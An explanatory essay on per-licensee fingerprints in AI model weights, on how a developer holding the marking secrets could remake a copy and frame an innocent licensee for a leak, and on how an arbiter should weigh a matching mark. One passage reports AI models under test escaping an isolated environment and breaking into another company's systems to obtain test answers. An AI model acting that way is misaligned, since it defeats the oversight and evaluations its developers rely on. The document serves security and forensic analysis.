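# When an AI developer can reproduce every licensee's marked model: the risk of framing a licensee for a leak

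## How marked model copies work and why the developer can reproduce them

AI companies that keep their models closed usually run them on their own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Some customers cannot do this because laws or contracts require them to keep their data on site, so a developer may install the model on their premises instead. These installed copies can leak. The developer can hide a different mark in each one so that a leaked copy can be traced to the customer who received it.

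The developer makes each customer's marked copy and, with the usual marking methods, can make it again. An employee of the developer, or an intruder in its systems, could therefore release a copy that carries an innocent customer's mark. No such case involving an AI model is publicly known, but cryptographers described the problem for digital goods in general in the 1990s.

### Closed models in customers' buildings

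At the start of December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that Claude can now run inside a customer's own data centre through a product called AWS AI Factories. According to Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026), the customer supplies the building, power and network connection, and AWS installs, operates and maintains the machines. OpenAI's models are becoming available the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). The customer's software calls the models through AWS's Bedrock service, much as it would call a model in a distant data centre.

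A model that runs in a customer's building must be stored on machines there, but that does not mean the customer can open the file. AWS states that only its own personnel may operate the infrastructure, and ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* points out that the arrangement is not a download of the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found no information on who owns the model's weights and no statement that the customer owns them or can take them along. None of these sources reports that a customer can reach the raw weights or that Anthropic or OpenAI puts a different mark in each customer's copy.

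OpenAI made an earlier delivery by hand. Its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* set out a plan, with Microsoft, to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running there on a classified network, on a machine that researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories share. An OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to Keating's (2026) Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes at length. Again, there is no report of whether the copy was marked or who at the laboratory can read the file.

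So developers do send closed weights to customers' sites, but neither deployment is known to use marked copies. Marks matter most in a simpler arrangement, where an organisation, the licensee, receives the file under contract and runs it on its own machines.

### Weights and the four steps of a mark

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The developer paid to produce them, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Suppose a developer has licensed a model with 70 billion weights to 40 organisations. At two bytes per weight, the file is 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If all 40 licensees hold identical files and one appears on a public download site, nothing in it shows which licensee's copy it is. The worry is realistic, since Mistral, a French developer, blamed a customer's employee for the 2024 leak of a model that circulated as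 Miqu.

A mark is a hidden change to a model's weights or behaviour that is different for each recipient. The marking process has four steps.

1. Assign. The developer chooses a mark for each licensee and enters it in an assignment register, the record of which mark belongs to whom.
2. Embed. The developer alters the unmarked model until it carries the mark, usually through a short round of further training known as fine-tuning. For this it needs a marking secret: the seed, key or list of triggers that defines that licensee's mark.
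3. Deliver. The licensee receives the altered weights, which are its marked copy.
4. Detect. When a suspect copy turns up, the developer reads the mark with a detection key and looks up the result in the register.

Many technical papers call these marks fingerprints, and some call them watermarks. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, instead uses "model fingerprinting" to mean matching a suspect model to a known one by features the model already has, without any embedded secret. Such a match could show that a leaked file descends from the developer's model, but it would be little help in choosing among 40 licensees, since all 40 copies descend from that model.

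### A mark in the weights

Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, introduced the idea of giving every user of a neural network a separate mark. Their method writes the mark into the weights themselves. The developer starts with a set of $v$ vectors, $\mathbf{u}_1$ to $\mathbf{u}_v$, each of length one and all at right angles to one another, and in the simpler version of the scheme licensee $j$ gets the vector $\mathbf{f}_j = \mathbf{u}_j$. The developer also generates a secret random matrix $\mathbf{X}$. It then fine-tunes the model to minimise

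$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \gamma \, \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbf{f}_j - \mathbf{X}\mathbf{w})$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary training loss, which maintains the model's performance on its task, and $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of averaged weights from the layer that will hold the mark. The last term is the mean squared difference between the licensee's vector and $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}$, and $\gamma$ sets how much that difference counts. Training adjusts the weights until $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}$ is very close to the licensee's vector. Without the secret matrix $\mathbf{X}$, these adjustments should show no recognizable pattern.

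To identify the mark in a suspect copy, the developer computes $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}$ from the copy's weights and correlates the result with each licensee's vector. For example, in a made-up case with four licensees, licensee 3 has the vector (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and the suspect copy yields (0.48, 0.53, −0.46, −0.51). The correlations with the four licensees' vectors are 0.02, 0.00, 0.99 and −0.05. Only the third is large, so the copy carries licensee 3's mark.

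The simple version needs one dimension per licensee, so the invented developer needs 40. A second version gives each licensee a combination of the basis vectors, which requires fewer dimensions and helps to identify licensees who average their copies to blur the marks. With 25 dimensions and a block size of four (a parameter of the code), the formula in *DeepMarks* gives (25² − 25)/(4² − 4) = 50 distinct marks, and the developer can identify up to three colluders.

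Chen and colleagues tested all this on small image classifiers. Their paper matters because it introduced per-user marks and its method is easy to follow, but it is not evidence that the same marks would survive in a language model with 70 billion weights.

### A mark in the behaviour

The other main approach teaches the model to give odd answers to particular prompts, rather than altering the statistics of its weights. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on pairs of a key and a response. The key is a prompt, 16 tokens long in their main experiments (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the response is a single token. A marked model gives the chosen response when it receives the key.

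Much of the paper is about choosing the response. A random response would be distinctive, but a model that has to learn thousands of absurd answers to ordinary questions gets worse at other tasks. A likely response would avoid this harm, but it wouldn't show that a model was marked, because an unmarked model might give it too. As a compromise, the developer ranks the tokens that the unmarked model might produce next, excludes the most probable ones that together cover 80% of the probability, and picks the response at random from the next three. These responses are sensible but uncommon, with an average probability of 0.014 under the unmarked model.

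Suppose the key is a question about what to pack for an October weekend in a small coastal town. An unmarked model would probably open its answer with something like "Layers" or "Warm". The developer trains licensee 17's copy to open with "Books". Licensee 18's copy was not trained on that pair, so it answers in the usual way, but it has pairs of its own. To read the mark, the developer sends a suspect model the keys on each licensee's list and counts the expected responses. The developer does not need the model's file, so the method also works on a model running behind somebody else's website.

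Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 such pairs, about a hundred times more than earlier methods managed, into Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, without making it less useful. A developer needs many pairs because once it demonstrates one in public, it has to assume that others will filter that pair out. More pairs also make a chance match less likely. If 20 keys all draw the expected response, the probability that a model without the mark would do the same is at most about two in 100 million by the paper's bound, provided the random choices behind the pairs stayed secret. The paper also covers the case relevant to licensees, in which an owner supplies a model to several hosts and puts different pairs in each host's copy.

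### Making the same copy again

After delivery, a developer using *DeepMarks* still has the unmarked model, the matrix, the basis vectors and the register of which mark went to which licensee. These are the inputs to step two, so the developer can run that step again with licensee 17's vector and get another copy with licensee 17's mark. With trigger-and-response marks, it needs only the unmarked model and licensee 17's list of pairs, which it also still has.

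The developer has to keep the data it used to mark the models, because it needs that data to detect the marks. It needs the matrix and the vectors to read a *DeepMarks* mark, and it needs the pairs to test a model for them. In both schemes, largely the same secret information is used to detect a mark and to create it. A developer that can trace a leak to licensee 17 can therefore also make a copy that appears to have leaked from licensee 17, as long as it still has the unmarked model, which it will because that model is its product.

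The *DeepMarks* detector needs no stored original, so the developer can delete its stored versions of the delivered copies without losing the ability to trace leaks, which is a good reason to do so. But the developer could still remake a copy. The remade copy would probably differ from the delivered one in many small details, because fine-tuning seldom gives exactly the same numbers twice unless someone has taken care to make it repeatable. Neither detector uses those details. One measures a projection of the weights and the other counts answers, so both would identify the remade copy as licensee 17's.

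The work is also inexpensive by a developer's standards, since fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training. Newer research aims to reduce that cost further. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a system that generates the necessary weight changes from a short text description containing a trigger and the desired output, such as a user ID. The system is meant to let developers issue new marks quickly as customers and licence terms change, but it would also make it easier to issue an old mark a second time.

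Developer custody is this ability to obtain a licensee's marked copy, either from storage or by making it again. The two marking papers give it little attention, which is reasonable given their aims. Chen and colleagues list ten requirements for a good scheme and consider three attacks (fine-tuning, compression and collusion), all carried out by users. One requirement is that an innocent user should very rarely be accused, but it concerns false alarms from the detector. Nasery and colleagues mention earlier work on dishonest owners, but that work is about owners who falsely claim somebody else's model, not owners who leak their own model with a customer's mark in it.

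### The customer's rights problem

In 1996, two cryptographers working on marks for digital goods observed that every marking scheme then known was symmetric, meaning that both the buyer and the merchant knew the marked copy. If the merchant later found that copy somewhere it should not be, there was no proof that the buyer had put it there rather than the merchant. The cryptographers proposed asymmetric schemes, in which only the buyer holds the marked copy, but a merchant who later finds it can still identify the buyer and prove the match to a third party. Both model-marking methods above are symmetric, since the developer embeds the mark itself and has the finished copy before the licensee does.

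The difficulty later became known as the customer's rights problem. Williams, Treharne and Ho (2010), in *On the Importance of One-Time Key Pairs in Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols*, trace the term to a 1998 paper by Qiao and Nahrstedt and define customers' rights as the assurance that nobody can fabricate evidence against a buyer. The problem also affects honest sellers, who may be quite sure that a buyer leaked a copy but unable to prove that the leak did not come from their own side. Williams and colleagues also argue that a dishonest buyer benefits from a scheme that fails to protect buyers, because the buyer can plausibly deny the leak. This is one reason why sellers as well as buyers might want the later protocols that hide the marked copy from the seller.

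Suppose a 140-gigabyte file appears on a public download site, and the developer with 40 licensees runs its detector and finds licensee 17's mark. Suppose also that the reading is beyond dispute, because nearly all of licensee 17's keys produce the right response and the other 39 licensees' keys produce almost none. It may still be wrong to blame licensee 17 for the leak. A misread mark, where the detector reports licensee 17 although the file carries another licensee's mark or none, is a separate problem with separate remedies.

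At least two explanations fit the detector's result. In one, an employee of licensee 17 copied the file to a drive, or an intruder took it from licensee 17's servers. In the other, somebody with access to the developer's systems found the delivered copy in a storage folder, or recreated it by running the embedding script with licensee 17's entry from the register, and then uploaded it. The second case is framing even if that person chose the file at random and had no grudge against licensee 17, because the mark points to an organisation that did not leak the model. The detector's output is the same in both cases, and licensee 17 would probably reply that the developer had the copy too, whether it was innocent or guilty.

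## Finding what can reproduce a licensee's copy, and who can reach it

If a licensee accused of a leak replies that the developer also had the copy, the developer needs an inventory showing exactly where that copy was held. The inventory lists finished copies first, then the materials someone could use to make another. For each item, it records who can read it, who can grant access to it, and what trace reading it leaves. A licensee can ask for the inventory before signing a contract, and an arbiter can ask for it after a leak.

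### Finished copies

The first place to look is the release store, where the developer's release team puts each licensee's finished file. From there the file went to a delivery server, and licensee 17 downloaded it. Delivery servers often keep a file for a while in case the download fails. A cache along the way may hold another copy, and the nightly backup may include all of these. If licensee 17 reported a fault, a support engineer may also have loaded its model onto a support machine. The staff who tested the model before release may never have deleted their copies.

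A search for the exact file will miss some of these. Engineers often quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so it runs on cheaper hardware. At four bits per weight, licensee 17's copy shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35, and its hash (a short number computed from a file's contents) changes completely, but the mark may well survive. *Prompt2Fingerprint* reports that, in tests on models of up to seven billion weights, more than 94% of marks were still detectable after quantisation to eight bits. The inventory therefore has to cover every file derived from a marked copy.

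A thief can take a less secure copy of the weights from elsewhere, however well the developer guards the main store. RAND, a US research organisation, treats stray copies as a basic security problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). At the second of the report's five security levels, RAND accepts that researchers may have copied weights to other servers and asks the developer either to block copies that break the rules or to search the network for them regularly.

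### The ingredients of a new copy

The second part of the inventory covers what someone would need to reproduce a licensee's copy: the unmarked weights, the marking code and the licensee's marking secret. To blame licensee 17 specifically, they would also need the assignment register, unless the secrets are already labelled with the licensees' names.

Even after deleting all 40 finished copies, the developer can rebuild every one of them from the unmarked model and the marking secrets. The secrets are also much easier to store than the copies, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 140 gigabytes each. If each secret is a 32-byte seed, a random number from which the marking code always derives the same mark, the secrets for all 40 licensees take up only 1,280 bytes.

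This difference in size also weakens some defences designed for weights. RAND suggests, for example, a secure machine on which researchers can run any code but which limits how much data leaves it, perhaps to 400 kilobytes per hour. At that rate, a 140-gigabyte model would take about 40 years to get out, while the 1,280 bytes of secrets would take about 12 seconds. A thief with only the secrets would still need weights to mark, but any unmarked copy that leaked later would do. Another licensee already has weights, but if it added licensee 17's mark to them, the copy would probably show both marks.

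### Who can read an item and who can grant access

For the invented developer, the inventory might look like this. The 300 engineers include most of the other groups, which otherwise do not overlap.

| Item | Who can read it | Who can grant access | Trace of a read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release store, 40 copies | Release team (6) | Platform administrators (4) | Account and time |
| Delivery server, leftover copy | Release team | Platform administrators | Download log, 90 days only |
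| Backups of all stores | Backup administrators (3) | Platform administrators | Log of restores |
| Support machine, licensee 17's copy | Support engineers (11) | Support lead, one of the 11 | None, shared login |
| Test machine, quantised copy | Evaluation staff (8) | Evaluation lead, one of the 8 | Login times |
| Unmarked weights | Release team, researchers (25) | Platform administrators | Account and time |
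| Marking code | All engineers (300) | Platform administrators | Repository log |
| Marking secrets | Release team | Platform administrators | Account and time |
| Assignment register | Release team, account managers (10) | Platform administrators | None, a shared spreadsheet |

Before any clean-up, 32 people can obtain licensee 17's marked copy: six on the release team, 11 in support, eight in evaluation, three backup administrators and four platform administrators. The platform administrators count even if they cannot currently read the files, because they can give themselves access.

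Deleting every finished copy, including those in the backups, is worth doing because the support and evaluation staff could then no longer obtain a licensee's copy, but 13 people still could. The release team can read both the unmarked weights and the secrets, the backup administrators can restore both, and the platform administrators can grant themselves access to both. The 25 researchers were never counted because they can read the unmarked weights but none of the secrets.

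The inventory should also include programs. The job that embeds the marks runs under its own account, which can read the weights and the secrets, and anyone who can change the job's code can access everything that account can. If each of the 300 engineers could change the marking code without a second person's approval, about 300 people could reproduce a licensee's copy. RAND's third level requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the requirement.

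The last column matters most after a leak. At its lowest level, RAND asks for a log of which account read the weights and when. At the next level, it asks for a log that staff can add to but not edit. The support machine in the table has neither log, so nobody could later rule out any of the 11 support engineers.

### Making the same mark twice

The requirements for remaking a copy, and the chance that it will be identical to the file licensee 17 received, depend on the kind of mark.

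In the simplest case, the code adds a fixed pattern of small numbers, or one derived from a seed, directly to the unmarked weights. *Prompt2Fingerprint* mentions an earlier method of this type, FP-VEC, in which the owner trains a "fingerprint vector" and then adds it to a model. Repeating the training might produce a different vector, but adding the same vector to the same weights in the same number format produces a bit-for-bit identical file.

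To reproduce a copy with trigger-and-response marks like those of Nasery and colleagues, the developer has to repeat a round of fine-tuning, and the result usually differs a little from the original. Training programs shuffle their examples and make other random choices. Even with those choices fixed, the result can differ because a computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and may not use the same order every time, and over many training steps these differences can spread through the whole model. To get an identical file, the developer has to fix the random choices, the software, the type of hardware and the order of operations.

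Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, present a method that is repeatable in one part and not in the other. The owner chooses a set $Q$ of questions, ten in the paper's standard setting, and a list $R$ of 256 short responses such as "Sure". A hash function then picks the response to each question $q_i$:

$$H_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R), \qquad j = H_i \bmod 256$$

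The symbol ∥ means joining the texts end to end. The model must learn to answer $q_i$ with response number $j$. Every hash covers the full set of questions, so changing one question changes the calculation for all of them. Anyone who has $Q$ and $R$ can recompute the answers, so the developer does not need to store them.

The hash prevents a stranger from observing a model's behavior and then inventing questions to fit it. With ten questions, the chance of guessing all the answers is (1/256)<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>24</sup>. But Russinovich and colleagues promise this protection only against people who do not fine-tune the model. The developer's staff can fine-tune it, and they have the questions. If one of them embeds licensee 17's questions in a fresh copy, the hashes will all be correct, so checking them won't reveal the forgery.

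Anyone who checks a match also learns the secret, because the developer proves the match by showing them the questions, the list of responses and the hash function. These are what somebody needs to embed the mark again. If the developer has already proved a match to an outside expert or an opposing lawyer, that person belongs in the inventory.

Licensees can collude by comparing their copies to find the marks, and the method's defence against this has a similar effect. Russinovich and colleagues make every pair of copies share at least two questions, which requires at least $N(N-1)$ questions for $N$ copies. With 40 licensees that is 1,560 questions, and at least 78 of the questions in licensee 17's copy also appear on other licensees' lists. The detector needs only two correct answers out of ten to declare a match, so the secrecy of licensee 17's list depends on the secrecy of the other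 39.

The hash produces the same answers every time, but training the model to give those answers results in different weights each time. The training adds random tokens before and after the questions and stops when the model gives each correct answer with at least 90% probability, which may take more steps in some runs than others. Russinovich and colleagues made three marked versions of each model to average out this randomness. For one model with eight billion weights, the three runs took 523, 611 and 71 minutes on eight processors, although some of that spread may be due to different questions.

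A remade copy would still pass the test. If it has a 90% chance of getting each answer right, it will get at least two out of ten right more than 99.99% of the time. An unmarked model does so about four or five times in 100,000, by the paper's estimate. The threshold is low so that the owner can still recognise a stolen model after a thief has retrained or compressed it. A test that tolerates that much change will also tolerate the small differences between two training runs.

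In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, the developer trains a second neural network, the generator, once to turn text descriptions into marks. The generator outputs an adapter, a compact set of changes to the model's weights. For each layer it changes, it produces two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the change. The shorter dimension of each matrix is eight in the paper's standard setting, so a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs needs 8 × 8,192 + 8 × 8,192 = 131,072 new numbers, compared with 67 million in the layer itself.

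Training the generator took between 25 and 120 hours on a single graphics card, depending on the model's size. After that, a new mark takes one pass through the generator. In tests on 300 descriptions it had not seen, at least 96% of the marks worked on every model. A mark counted as working if the trigger made the model's output measurably more similar to the intended response, which is a fairly weak standard.

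The generator makes no random choices when it produces an adapter, so the same description should give the same adapter on the same software and hardware, though the paper does not test this. A developer that uses this method has to add the generator, the descriptions and any saved adapters to its inventory. Combining a saved adapter with the unmarked model reproduces the delivered copy exactly, without running the generator again.

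| Kind of mark | Needed to make it again, besides the unmarked weights | Result of a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change | The pattern, or its seed and the code | Identical file if the number format is the same |
| Fine-tuned triggers | The prompts and responses, the training code | Usually a different file that passes detection |
| Chain & Hash | The questions, the response list, the training code | Same answers, usually a different file that passes detection |
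| Generated adapter | The generator and the text description | Probably an identical file on the same system |

A developer can find out which case applies to its system by marking the same model twice with a test mark that belongs to no licensee, then comparing the hashes of the two files. It should do this before any dispute, because the result affects what comparing files can later prove.

### Why the developer keeps all this

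The developer has reasons besides detection to keep secrets and copies. A licensee whose storage fails will want its file again. When the developer improves the model, it has to mark and deliver 40 new copies, and reusing each licensee's existing mark is easier than starting a new register.

Support is a good reason to keep the ability to reproduce a licensee's copy, because the mark itself can cause a fault. In one test by Russinovich and colleagues, marking a model lowered its score on a set of school maths problems by about 6%. If licensee 17 complains that its model has become worse at arithmetic and nobody else has noticed, an engineer may need licensee 17's exact copy to find out why.

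Some of these reasons expire sooner than others. The developer can delete the support copy once the engineer has fixed the fault, and the delivery copy once licensee 17 confirms that it has the file. Only detection requires the developer to keep the secrets for as long as the marked copies are in use.

### Thieves, accidents and deliberate framing

A thief who wants a good model may take whichever file is easiest to reach, without knowing or caring that it is marked. This is probably more likely than deliberate framing because it requires only an ordinary theft. If the thief takes one file at random from a release store with 40 marked copies, an innocent licensee is certain to come under suspicion, and there is a one in 40 chance that it will be licensee 17.

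An inside thief who knows about the marks has a reason to prefer a marked copy. No licensee received the unmarked model, so if it became public, investigators would start with the people at the developer who had read access to it. If a marked copy became public, they would start with the licensee whose mark it carried. The mark matters only if the thief expects the copy to become public, so a spy who plans to use the model secretly gains little from it.

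Plenty of recent evidence shows that insiders and outsiders gain access to things at AI companies that they should not. None of the incidents below was a case of framing, and none is known to have involved a marked model.

Employees are the most obvious risk. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that he had no authorisation to enter the room, and that prosecutors have not yet proved the allegations in court. He also allegedly used an internal search tool to learn where executives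 would be. An inventory that lists only official permissions would miss that kind of access.

According to the same Reuters report, former OpenAI employees and others familiar with the company considered its controls lax. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. Even if that is entirely right, an inventory has to track each ingredient separately, because a developer may guard its weights well and still leave its marking code, or a file of seeds saved next to the code, readable by every engineer.

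Careless employees can do as much damage as malicious ones. RAND attributes a large part of insider risk to people who mean no harm, and cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data, almost seven times the size of the 40 marked copies. If a support engineer leaves licensee 17's model in a publicly readable folder and a stranger finds and shares it, the mark will falsely implicate licensee 17, just as it would if someone had framed them deliberately.

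Contractors and suppliers often have access that the developer's staff list does not show. In April 2026, a small group in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model restricted to about 40 organisations. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was from previously leaked information about the company's practices. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The group could use the model, but there is no report that it obtained the weights.

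An intruder who takes over an employee's account can reach whatever that employee can reach, so the 32 people in the invented inventory give an intruder 32 accounts to target. According to the report carried by NDTV, the security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026, with help from a rival company's AI model, and reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository.

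Developers now give AI agents credentials to write code and run jobs, so agents need their own entries. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how OpenAI models under test left an isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the test answers. It also raises the possibility that a malicious employee could use a well-behaved agent to steal weights. An agent that can read both the unmarked model and the marking secrets should count as a member of the release team, and so should anyone who can instruct it.

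Finally, the company's own management might frame a licensee to end a contract, gain an advantage in a dispute or hide a breach of its own systems. Hiding a breach would not require forgery. If someone stole a licensee's marked copy from the release store, the company could announce the mark and not mention the theft. A licensee cannot rule this out from outside, because the company also controls the permissions and logs on which the inventory depends.

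### The RSA breach of 2011

The closest precedent for a supplier that holds secrets for all its customers is RSA, a security company that sold login tokens called SecurID. Each token displays a new number every 30 to 60 seconds. *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011), an analysis on Columbia University's computer science website, explains that the token contains a clock $T$ and a secret key $K$, or seed, and displays $H(K, T)$, where $H$ is a hash function. The customer's server does the same calculation with the same key, and lets the user in if the numbers match and the user's PIN is correct. Anyone who has $K$ can produce the right number without the token.

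RSA had about 40 million tokens in use at more than 25,000 organisations in 2009, according to eWEEK's *RSA warns SecurID customers of data breach*. In March 2011 RSA told customers in an open letter that intruders had taken information related to SecurID. It did not say whether this included the seeds, but said it was confident that the information would not allow a successful direct attack on a customer. In June, in a letter quoted in Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*, RSA confirmed that the stolen information had been used in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor. Lockheed Martin said it had stopped the attack. An Ars Technica report, reposted by The Geek Herald (2011), cited sources close to RSA who said that the March breach had compromised seeds.

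For about three months, customers could not tell from RSA's statements whether their secrets were safe. Licensees would be in the same position if an intruder got into a developer's key store, and they might never hear about the intrusion.

*The RSA SecurID Problem* asked whether RSA could recalculate its customers' keys. A manufacturer might be tempted to derive each key from the token's serial number and one master secret, $K = G(K', \text{serial number})$, where $G$ is another hash function. Anyone who learned $K'$ could then compute the key of any token whose serial number they knew. The paper stressed that this was a question for customers to put to their suppliers, not a finding about RSA. A model developer that derives its 40 seeds from one master seed takes the same risk, because a thief then needs only 32 bytes instead of 1,280.

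The analysis also noted that both sides have reason to want the supplier to keep a backup of the customer's keys, because a customer that loses its key database locks out all its users. A store of master secrets is also hard to keep offline, because some customer will always need it. Both points apply to a developer that redelivers and updates models for 40 licensees. The security blog Darknet (2011) took a firmer view, arguing that RSA should not know its clients' seeds or be able to regenerate them.

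Unlike a stolen SecurID seed, which helps a thief log in as a customer's employee, a stolen marking secret helps a thief make a leak look as if it came from a licensee. The developer is also worse off than RSA in one respect, because RSA could make the old seeds useless by replacing the tokens. A developer can send out 40 copies with new marks, but the old copies will still run, and a file with licensee 17's old mark could appear years later.

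### One store for everything

At RAND's third security level, which is meant to protect against insiders and organised criminals, the developer keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed places and lets at most 20 people make copies. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless very few people have access, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

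RAND addresses the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and its advice is sound against theft. But with framing, a breach of a single store could implicate every licensee at once. Suppose each store has a 2% chance of being breached in a given year. If one store serves all 40 licensees, there is a 2% chance of a breach that affects them all. With five independent stores of eight licensees each, the chance of at least one breach rises to 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.6%, but a breach would usually affect only eight licensees. Either way, the expected number of licensees affected is 0.8, and licensee 17's own risk is 2%.

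Dividing the licensees among several stores therefore means that each breach exposes fewer of them, but it doesn't make licensee 17 any safer. If keeping them all in one store lets the developer afford better protection and cut the annual risk of a breach to 1%, licensee 17 should prefer the single store.

Keeping the unmarked weights and the marking secrets apart is more promising. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report about research know-how rather than weights, makes compartmentalisation its central principle, which includes limiting the places where a complete insight exists. For marked models, this means limiting the places where anyone can find both the weights and the secrets. A developer that followed the earlier advice closely might keep the weights in one well-guarded store, open to 20 trusted people, and put the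 secrets there too because it is the safest place available. Each of those 20 people could then make a copy that incriminates any licensee.

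## Working out what a matching mark proves when two parties held the copy

A leaked file with licensee 17's mark may have come from the licensee, through an employee or an intruder, or from the developer, as a stored or remade copy. Even if everyone accepts that the developer read the mark correctly, it does little to help an arbiter judge how likely each explanation is.

### The match under each explanation

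Forensic scientists have the same problem with DNA. In *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022) separate the question of whose DNA it is from the question of how it got there. In one of their examples, a stolen car hits a group of pedestrians and two men run away. Both later admit they were in the car, but each says the other was driving. DNA that only places them in the car doesn't help, because neither man disputes being there. DNA on the driver's airbag might help. Licensee 17 is in a similar position if it accepts the leaked file carries its mark but denies the file came from its side.

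Let $L$ mean that the copy left through the licensee's custody, $D$ that it left through the developer's, and $E$ the evidence, which for now is only the detector's report of licensee 17's mark. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(L \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid L)}{P(E \mid D)}$$

The vertical bar means "given". The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which compare the two explanations before anyone considers the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation. Their product is the posterior odds. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the evidence does not change the odds.

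Suppose the detector finds the mark in 99% of the copies that carry it. That rate is the same whether the copy leaked from the developer or the licensee, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.99 = 1. In practice the ratio could differ slightly from 1, since a thief on one side might be more likely to retrain the model and damage the mark.

A lower false-match rate doesn't help show whose copy leaked. Nasery and colleagues bound the false-match rate at two in 100 million for a match on 20 keys, which makes such a match about 50 million times more probable if the file carries the mark than if it doesn't. This is excellent evidence that the detector didn't misread the file, but both sides already agree on that. The match is equally probable whether the file leaked from the licensee or from the developer, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1 however accurate the detector is.

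A developer might still claim that there is only a two in 100 million chance that licensee 17 is innocent. This claim makes the error that Hicks and colleagues call transposing the conditional, which means confusing the probability of the evidence given an explanation with the probability of the explanation given the evidence. It also compares licensee 17's guilt with the possibility that the model is unmarked, instead of the disputed possibility that the marked copy came from the developer's own systems.

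These numbers illustrate the customer's rights problem. Asymmetric schemes address it, but Pfitzmann and Waidner noted in *Anonymous Fingerprinting* (1997) that a real trial would still have to consider whether someone had stolen the data from an honest buyer. Likewise, a high probability for $L$ does not show that licensee 17 probably did anything wrong.

### Three invented cases

If the match leaves the odds unchanged, the answer depends on how likely each side was to leak the copy. The figures below are invented. In each case, the copy has a 1% chance per year of leaking through licensee 17, and the calculation ignores the rare year in which both sides leak it.

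In case A, there is a 0.5% chance per year that an insider at the developer who wants to harm licensee 17 releases the licensee's copy. The odds that the copy came through the licensee are 1% to 0.5%, or 2 to 1, so the probability is 2/(2 + 1), or 67%.

In case B, an intruder might take one of the 40 stored copies at random. The chance of a breach is 4% per year, so the chance of a breach that releases licensee 17's copy is 4%/40 = 0.1% per year. The odds that licensee 17 leaked the copy are therefore 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

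In case C, the developer has deleted its finished copies and divided its secrets so that nobody can make a marked copy alone. If that cuts the chance of a leak through the developer to 0.02% per year, the odds are 50 to 1 that the leak came through the licensee, a probability of 98%.

The mark and the detector are the same in all three cases, so a better detector would not strengthen the developer's accusations here. The developer would strengthen them a lot by restricting its own access to licensees' copies.

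The licensee's security matters just as much. This table gives the probability that the copy came through licensee 17 when its yearly risk is below or above 1%.

| Licensee 17's yearly risk | Case A (developer 0.5%) | Case B (developer 0.1%) | Case C (developer 0.02%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| 1% | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| 3% | 86% | 97% | 99% |

A very careful licensee in case A is probably innocent, even though its mark is in the file. A real developer might face both the insider of case A and the intruder of case B. Their combined risk is 0.6%, which lowers the 67% to 63%.

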